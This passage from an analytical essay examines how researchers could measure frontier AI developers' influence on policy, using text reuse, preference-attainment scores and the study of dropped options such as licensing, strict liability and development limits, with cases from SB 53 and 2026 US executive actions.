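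But Anthropic may have helped shape the California wording that it later borrowed. Amodei has said that an earlier, stricter draft from the company was one of the inputs to SB 53. Anthropic also commented on a draft of the expert report that the bill was meant to put into law, and wrote that many of the report's recommendations reflected practices it already followed. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already had. An idea could have gone from a company's practice into the report, then the law, and then the company's federal bill, and comparing the law with the federal bill would show only the last step.

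Dated drafts could also settle the earlier steps. Anthropic would be the likely source of "frontier developer" and the threshold of 50 if its 2025 draft used them before the bill did and no older document, such as a legislator's memo, contained them.

The 50-death threshold and the term "frontier AI framework" may have come from different sources. Another staff analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, gives the threshold as 50 deaths but still uses the earlier term, "safety and security protocol", so the threshold probably changed first.

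SB 53 and Anthropic's federal draft define the threshold in nearly identical terms, but SB 53 uses it for planning and disclosure, while the draft used it to limit blocking orders. SB 53 covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the draft's blocking power did not, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

A small edit to SB 53 substantially narrowed its coverage of cyberattacks. In July the bill covered a model able to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. By September it covered only attacks that a model carried out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The July wording would cover the danger of a gang directing a model, step by step, through an attack on hospital computers that kills 150 patients, but the September wording probably would not. A program that compares meanings would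 rate the two clauses as similar because both are about models and cyberattacks, so it takes a lawyer to notice that attacks directed by people are no longer covered.

### Measuring distance from the outcome

Preference attainment avoids the problem of wording by comparing positions. In its simplest form, a researcher puts every position on one scale and gives each group a score:

attainment = 1 − |*x* − *y*| / *R*

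Here *x* is what the group asked for, *y* is the final policy and *R* is the length of the scale. A group that gets exactly what it asked for scores 1.

Suppose an agency proposes that AI developers report serious incidents within 10 days. A frontier developer asks for 30 days, a safety group asks for 1, and a hospital association asks for 15. The final rule sets the deadline at 15 days. All of these positions can be placed on a scale from 0 to 30 days.

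| Group | Asked for | Distance from proposal | Distance from final rule | Attainment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 30 days | 20 | 15 | 0.50 | 5 days closer |
| Safety group | 1 day | 9 | 14 | 0.53 | 5 days farther |
| Hospital association | 15 days | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 5 days closer |

The safety group scores slightly higher than the developer because its position was close to the original proposal, even though the agency then moved away from that position and towards the developer's. The last column instead measures movement from the proposal to the final rule, and most careful studies use some version of this measure. It still misses earlier influence, for example if a developer talked the agency out of a one-day deadline before the proposal came out.

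The score can't separate the developer's influence from the hospitals', since the rule moved five days towards both their positions. The agency might have chosen 15 days because of the hospitals, even if it had never heard from the developer.

### What studies of attainment have found

In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008), Andreas Dür compared three methods: process tracing, which follows a decision step by step through documents and interviews; attributed influence, which asks participants who had influence; and preference attainment. Because preference attainment requires only the groups' positions and the result, it can detect influence through any channel, including private ones, but it doesn't show how a group succeeded or whether something else explains the result. Dür recommended combining methods. In the invented example, interviews with agency staff might reveal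 whose comment led them to choose 15 days.

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Susan Webb Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee studied more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments from 1994 to 2001. They recorded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation than the agency had proposed, and in which direction the final rule changed. Agencies tended to shift rules towards what business commenters wanted, and did so more when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters, while other groups had no comparable effect.

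Comparing businesses' requests with the rules adopted gives better evidence of their influence than counting meetings or dollars, because it connects requests to changes in the rules. But businesses may be good at spotting requirements that can't work, so an agency that corrects its mistakes would look as if it favoured them. The rules studied are also old and unrelated to AI.

Heike Klüver reached a different conclusion in *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), which covers 56 European Commission proposals and 2,696 interest groups. She estimated the positions of the groups and of the Commission's texts using Wordfish, a program that places documents on a scale according to how often particular words appear in them. She counted a group as successful if the Commission's final proposal was closer to the group's position than an earlier version had been.

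Klüver found no general advantage for business. Groups did better when their whole side could offer the European Commission more information, citizen support and economic weight. A large company could therefore lose to a side that included small charities. By this account, a frontier developer's lobbying budget should predict its success less well than the combined strength of everyone who wants the same outcome.

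The two studies don't contradict each other, because they cover different governments, stages and kinds of rule. They also measure positions differently. Yackee and Yackee had people read the comments, which is slow but picks up negations such as "not". Wordfish can process thousands of documents but uses only word counts. Two papers on licensing AI models, one for it and one against, might use "licence", "agency" and "model" equally often, so Wordfish could distinguish them only by other words, such as "burden" or "danger".

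### What a score leaves out

A preference attainment score assumes that groups ask for what they want, but many ask for more because they expect to bargain. If the developer in the example wanted 15 days but asked for 30, researchers who relied on its comment would give it a score of 0.50, even though it got everything it wanted and its true score is 1.00.

Groups can also ask for less than they want. Cimino said of Anthropic's federal draft that it "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law". Mowshowitz replied that people take a circulated bill to be what its author is asking for, and he took the draft to mean that Anthropic would accept a weak compromise. If Congress passed the draft unchanged, Anthropic would score 1.00 against the draft but lower against its stricter June framework, and it is hard to say which document reflects its real position.

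Changes on several issues are also hard to combine into one overall measure. In the September analysis, committee staff wrote that SB 53 had become narrower "to address opposition concerns", and they listed 13 kinds of change. The bill no longer required independent audits from 2030. The revenue threshold for its main duties had risen from $100 million to $500 million, the maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and contractors had lost whistleblower protection. Over the same summer, the threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or injuries to 50, which made the bill cover more risks. Counting 13 changes in one direction and one in the other reveals little about their overall effect without a judgment about how much each matters, such as the loss of audits compared with a smaller fine.

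The staff's explanation is more useful than any score because it gives a reason for the changes. It supports Amodei's claim that SB 53's author made compromises to reduce opposition from other companies, but it does not show who asked for which change. Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, still opposed the bill in September. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. Anthropic supported the bill. A preference attainment study that scored Anthropic on the final text would credit it with concessions that its competitors' allies may have won.

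Text reuse and preference attainment can only measure options that somebody wrote down. Suppose the safety group in the example wants the agency to license AI models but thinks the developers would make that impossible, so it asks only for a one-day reporting deadline. This time the agency agrees. The safety group scores 1.00 and the developer scores 0.03, but licensing appears in neither the comments nor the rule.

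## Detecting options that never reached the table

In the 1960s, political scientists who shared Dahl's approach to power thought nobody could study a missing option like this licence. Nelson Polsby, whom Lukes quotes, wrote in 1963 that for every event that happens there must be "an infinity of alternatives". In any given year, Congress does not license AI models, ban them or nationalise the companies that make them, nor does it do countless things nobody has thought of. Polsby was willing to study outcomes that many people in a community wanted and did not get, but he objected to outsiders picking the missing outcomes that they themselves cared about.

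Wolfinger complained in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971) that nobody had done empirical research explicitly on non-decisions, not even the scholars who had introduced the idea. If a theory predicts that people in some position will demand a change and they don't, either somebody's power stopped them or the theory was wrong, and he saw no way to tell which. Merelman was more constructive in a footnote to *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968), where he called past and present displays of power the most reliable guide to what people expect a powerful actor to do.

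Bachrach and Baratz replied in their 1970 book that non-decisions are themselves decisions, which researchers can observe. In Baltimore, for example, the mayor and business leaders defused Black residents' demands by appointing task forces. But Bachrach and Baratz looked for power only where somebody had a grievance, so their answer covers an aide who shelved a draft licensing bill, but not one who never thought of licensing.

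Lukes replied that someone may have used power even if this is hard to prove. He asked researchers to give grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have acted differently, and to identify how the powerful actor prevented it. He also suggested watching what people do when an actor's hold on them weakens, as in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Legislators' retirements allow a milder version of this test. If retiring members propose AI licences and members with similar views who face re-election do not, concern about re-election is probably holding the others back, though the pressure could come from voters as easily as from companies.

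### Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) is the best-known attempt to do what Wolfinger said nobody had done. Crenson asked why some American cities took up air pollution much later than others. He compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, while Gary depended on one, U.S. Steel, which had built the city.

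U.S. Steel seldom intervened openly. According to one campaigner, its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way. "If only there had been a fight," he said, "then something might have been accomplished!" Crenson concluded that people in Gary had expected the company to resist, and that for years this expectation alone kept the issue from coming up. When it did come up, largely because of the threat of state or federal action, the company's reputation still influenced the content of the city's ordinance.

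Crenson then tested the idea more widely, using interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended to get less attention where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry kept quiet about it. He also gave a reason for the neglect that does not depend on reputation. The costs of clean air fall on a few companies, which will object strongly, while the benefits are spread across a whole city, where few people will campaign for them.

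Lukes thought Crenson had met both of his requirements, but he admitted that Gary was an easy case. Hardly anyone wants to breathe poison, so we can safely assume that residents would have preferred cleaner air if it did not cost them their jobs. In a town with one dominant employer, it might have. If residents kept quiet to protect their jobs, they were making a choice, although U.S. Steel's position in the town had left them with bad options.

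Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked, and Crenson himself thought that party machines had little use for clean air because they couldn't hand it out as a favour. The 51-city comparison helps to separate the party's effect from the company's, but neglect of pollution may have produced industry's reputation for power, because leaders in a city that had ignored its pollution might have concluded that local industry must be powerful.

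Government institutions can also produce such differences. Szymanski (2025), in *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, examines why New Jersey built a stronger system after the Second World War than Ohio, which had been a pioneer. Both states were heavily industrial and worried about their economies. She explains the difference mainly by the institutions each state had inherited.

California is home to most of the leading American developers, yet it was among the first states to regulate them. Under a simple version of Crenson's argument, it should have been slow to do so. Its early action is less puzzling if California resembles East Chicago, with several rival companies in the same industry and no single company that everybody depends on. However, only three states had passed frontier safety laws by July 2026, too few to test the idea.

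### Making an inventory

The dispute suggests a procedure for studying missing options in AI policy:

1. List options that somebody other than the researcher has proposed, using research papers, foreign laws, past bills and opinion polls. This answers Polsby's objection to outsiders choosing the options themselves.
2. For each option, record the last place where it appeared and what it would have required. The label is not enough, because officials can disclaim a "licence" and still decide which models go on sale.
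3. Write down the rival explanations for its disappearance, and what each one predicts, before reading any private papers.
4. Look for evidence that separates them in drafts, emails, testimony and interviews, giving most weight to evidence from before the option disappeared.

Staff can find a respectable reason for almost anything afterwards, so the predictions need to be specific.

| Explanation | Evidence to expect if it is right |
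|---|---|
| Cost | Staff estimate the budget, then try a cheaper version |
| Legality | A lawyer raises the problem, and staff try wording that avoids it |
| Unpopularity | Staff cite polls or letters, and the option returns when opinion changes |
| No sponsor | Finished text exists, but no member will introduce it |
| Expected resistance from developers | Notes name a company, or the option survives with an exemption for it |

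Even a complete set of staff emails would not settle every case. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a researcher thinks fear of developers explains 30 of 100 shelved provisions. Staff emails mention that fear for 18 of those 30 provisions and for 14 of the other 70, which were shelved for other reasons. If the emails about a particular provision mention the fear, the chance that it was the cause rises from 30% to 56% (18 of 32). If they don't, the chance falls to about 18% (12 of 68). Searching the emails can therefore produce evidence against the claim as well as for it.

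### How licensing came and went

Licensing was an available option in May 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed it to the Senate. He suggested that a US or global agency could issue the licences, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted a softer version, in which the government would consider a "combination of licensing or registration" requirements. Registration is much weaker than licensing because officials learn that a model exists but gain no power to stop it.

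Senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency, including Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury. IBM's witness at the same hearing preferred rules for particular uses of AI, so the companies disagreed even then. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published an outline for an AI law under which an independent body would license advanced models.

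Licensing then lost ground. California's SB 1047 would have banned unreasonably dangerous releases without requiring a licence, and SB 53 dropped the ban. A bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would have required developers of the most advanced systems to join a federal testing programme before deploying them, which comes close to licensing. Altman had already changed his position. In May 2025, he told a different Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous", The Washington Post reported. OpenAI also rejected licences in its June 2026 plan for Congress.

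A lack of sponsors and a lack of draft legislation are unlikely to be major reasons for the decline of licensing. Blumenthal and Hawley were willing to sponsor it, and the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill would have required permits for the riskiest systems.

Legal doubt is a better explanation. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*, a report on the 2023 hearing, noted that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, which anyone can download. His argument is weaker for models that stay on their developers' servers. If the First Amendment was the main obstacle, drafts from 2023 and 2024 should show that staff tried to limit licences to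 models kept on servers before giving up.

The change of president in January 2025 explains part of the later decline, but Blumenthal and Hawley's outline had already gone more than a year without becoming a licensing law. Altman's public reversal came even later, so it can't have caused the early decline. OpenAI or its rivals may have opposed licensing privately much earlier. It is reasonable to suspect that a developer played a role in this period, but the public record does not show it.

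### The order that disclaimed licensing

The evidence on the 2026 executive order is much better because a draft leaked. President Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday, May 21, with leaders of the AI companies around him. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning.

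The draft order called for developers to voluntarily give the government up to 90 days with certain models before release. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks feared that this review would work like a licence and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. He had earlier indicated that he would not oppose the order. Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop frontier models, had also helped persuade the White House to call off the signing. OpenAI supported the order, and Fortune reported that Anthropic did too, so the industry as a whole did not stop it.

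Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave a different main reason, that Trump "just hates regulation". But he presumably already hated it on Wednesday, when the White House sent out the invitations, so his dislike can't explain why the plan changed overnight. The phone call can, though it probably worked because Sacks was telling the president something he already wanted to hear.

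Trump signed a revised order on June 2. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the review period had been cut from 90 days to 30. The objectors seem to have won a 12-day delay and a shorter review. They did not remove licensing, because the leaked draft already said that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The signed order kept that clause.

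The drafters wrote the clause before Sacks called. Frazier and Rozenshtein think they expected people to call the review a back-door licence and wrote the disclaimer to answer them. If Frazier and Rozenshtein are right, this is one of the clearest public examples of anticipated reaction in AI policy. It is unclear whether the drafters had in mind the reaction of Meta, xAI, Sacks or the president. A government lawyer might also have added the clause because a president generally needs a statute to create a licensing requirement. The drafters' emails could show which explanation is correct.

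Lukes distinguishes between an actor that changes the result and one that does enough to produce a result that something else would have produced anyway. Developers who opposed a licence in May 2026 may have been in the second position. Either Trump's own views or the lack of a statute might have kept a licence out of the order even if every developer had asked for one.

Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 of Trump's political allies urged him to adopt the stricter option, mandatory testing, but testing remained voluntary in the order. A draft order for a self-regulatory organisation stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, even though Google proposed that kind of body in its June paper.

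### Licensing without the name

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* describes an earlier framework, from the last days of the Biden administration, that already controlled exports of advanced models as well as chips. The Trump administration had scrapped that framework in 2025.

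OpenAI came next, giving only a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6 on June 26 at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Adam Conner sets out this sequence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). He concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing regime but argues that the steps together do. He repeated the description in *Lawfare* in October.

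He has a good case about the effect. OpenAI had planned an open launch, waited 12 days and went ahead once officials agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from a position more sceptical of regulation. But a licence set up by statute would normally come with published standards and a way to appeal, and the June system had neither. A researcher who recorded what officials did would find that they had controlled the release of at least one model, which a search for the word "licence" would miss because the word appears only in a clause ruling one out.

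Developers are unlikely to have caused this turn, since it hurt them. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer attributed the change to the administration's desire to take down Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also pointed to the administration's feud with Anthropic, which began when the company insisted on limits to military use of its models. The request to OpenAI fits this explanation less well, because OpenAI was not part of that feud.

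Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) presents the order as a continuation of Trump's way of governing, which relies on broad discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. That explanation would apply to both companies. It would also explain why the administration denied requiring a licence while controlling releases, because a formal licensing system would limit the officials who ran it as well as the companies.

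Some developers may still have contributed indirectly. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that if a settled process were blocked, an opaque one would take its place, and that a government facing an emergency without rules would overreach. If they are right, companies that helped keep a licensing statute off the agenda for three years would share some responsibility for what replaced it. But we would first need evidence that the companies did help keep it off the agenda.

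### Strict liability

Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm even if it was careful. Suppose an intruder uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, costing the hospital $40 million, and the developer had run every test a reasonable company would. The hospital could recover the full amount from the developer under strict liability, but would probably get nothing under ordinary negligence law.

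Strict liability has been proposed in both the EU and the United States. The European Parliament recommended it for operators of high-risk AI in 2020. The Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive was milder and would mainly have helped victims prove fault. The Commission decided to withdraw it in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. A separate EU law on defective products now covers software and does not require proof of fault, but the victim must show that the product was defective. In the United States, a 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries their models caused to non-users.

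Strict liability has reached legislatures, but the bills that passed had usually narrowed it. Companies have an obvious motive to oppose it, but so do insurers and small firms that build on other companies' models. Legislators may also prefer to see what courts do with existing law. In their June 2026 papers, Anthropic and OpenAI reject immunity or blanket immunity, a position that would preserve existing liability without making it strict. Adam's Law in California requires "reasonable" measures, so it also depends on how careful a company was.

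The drafts of Adam's Law would be a good place to look for narrowing. If an early version held companies liable for harmful outputs whatever precautions they had taken, and the word "reasonable" was added after a meeting with developers, the inventory could record a dated change and a possible cause. If the first draft already said "reasonable", the companies could not have had strict liability removed from the text, although the drafters might have left it out because they expected opposition.

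### Limits on development

A limit on development would stop a company from training a model, or one above a certain size, instead of controlling its release. The best-known proposal is an open letter from March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Neither the pause nor the moratorium happened.

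Judging by polls, unpopularity is a weak explanation for that. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Eighty per cent said yes, and 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. In a Future of Life Institute survey that autumn, 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it. Gallup's result deserves more weight because the institute campaigns for limits, but Gallup asked only about rules in general. Neither poll shows how many people would support a particular limit after hearing about its possible drawbacks for them.

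People can also want something without basing their vote on it, as Crenson argued about clean air. His point fits a limit on AI development well. A handful of companies would lose billions, while everyone else would get a lower chance of a disaster that might not happen. Legislators could neglect the option for that reason even if no developer had ever threatened anyone.

Competition with China is another strong rival explanation. Trump gave it as his reason for postponing even the voluntary order in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. An official who shares this concern will reject a national limit whatever OpenAI or Anthropic wants. The same official might accept an international limit, so transcripts and memos that discuss only a national one would leave part of the question open.

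In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both called for ways to slow or halt frontier development. Their statements make it possible to test whether officials had avoided the subject mainly because they expected these companies to resist. If so, some officials should now begin to raise it. If none do, either the companies' resistance was probably not the main obstacle, or officials don't believe the statements. Interviewers could distinguish between the two by asking officials what they think each company would oppose and comparing the answers with what the company has said.

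Companies also risk little by making these statements, because they support a pause only if every rival stops at once, which may never happen. Officials would learn much more from a draft bill that named who could order a stop and on what evidence.

### What would count against the claim

A claim that developers narrowed the options should lose credibility if staff papers show that an option was dropped before anyone considered how developers would react, or if developers stop opposing an option and it remains excluded. OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 comes close to the second test, since Congress still passed no licensing law. This is strong evidence against OpenAI's opposition having kept licensing out at that time, but weaker evidence about developers as a group, because others did not share its position.

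Comparisons between places can also count against the claim. If legislatures with no frontier developer nearby, and no reason to fear one, drop licensing as often as California or Congress does, cost or legal doubt becomes a better explanation than developer influence. Such places are hard to find because the same few companies sell their models and lobby almost everywhere.

The most useful comparison may be between options that developers opposed and options they were indifferent to. Most bills die anyway, so a long list of dead proposals that OpenAI or Google disliked is weak evidence of their influence. A researcher could take 50 provisions that developers opposed and 50 of similar cost and legal difficulty to which they were indifferent, then count how many in each group were dropped before a hearing. If 40 of the opposed provisions were dropped and only 25 of the others, the gap would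 need explaining. If 35 were dropped from each group, the developers' opposition would have made no visible difference.
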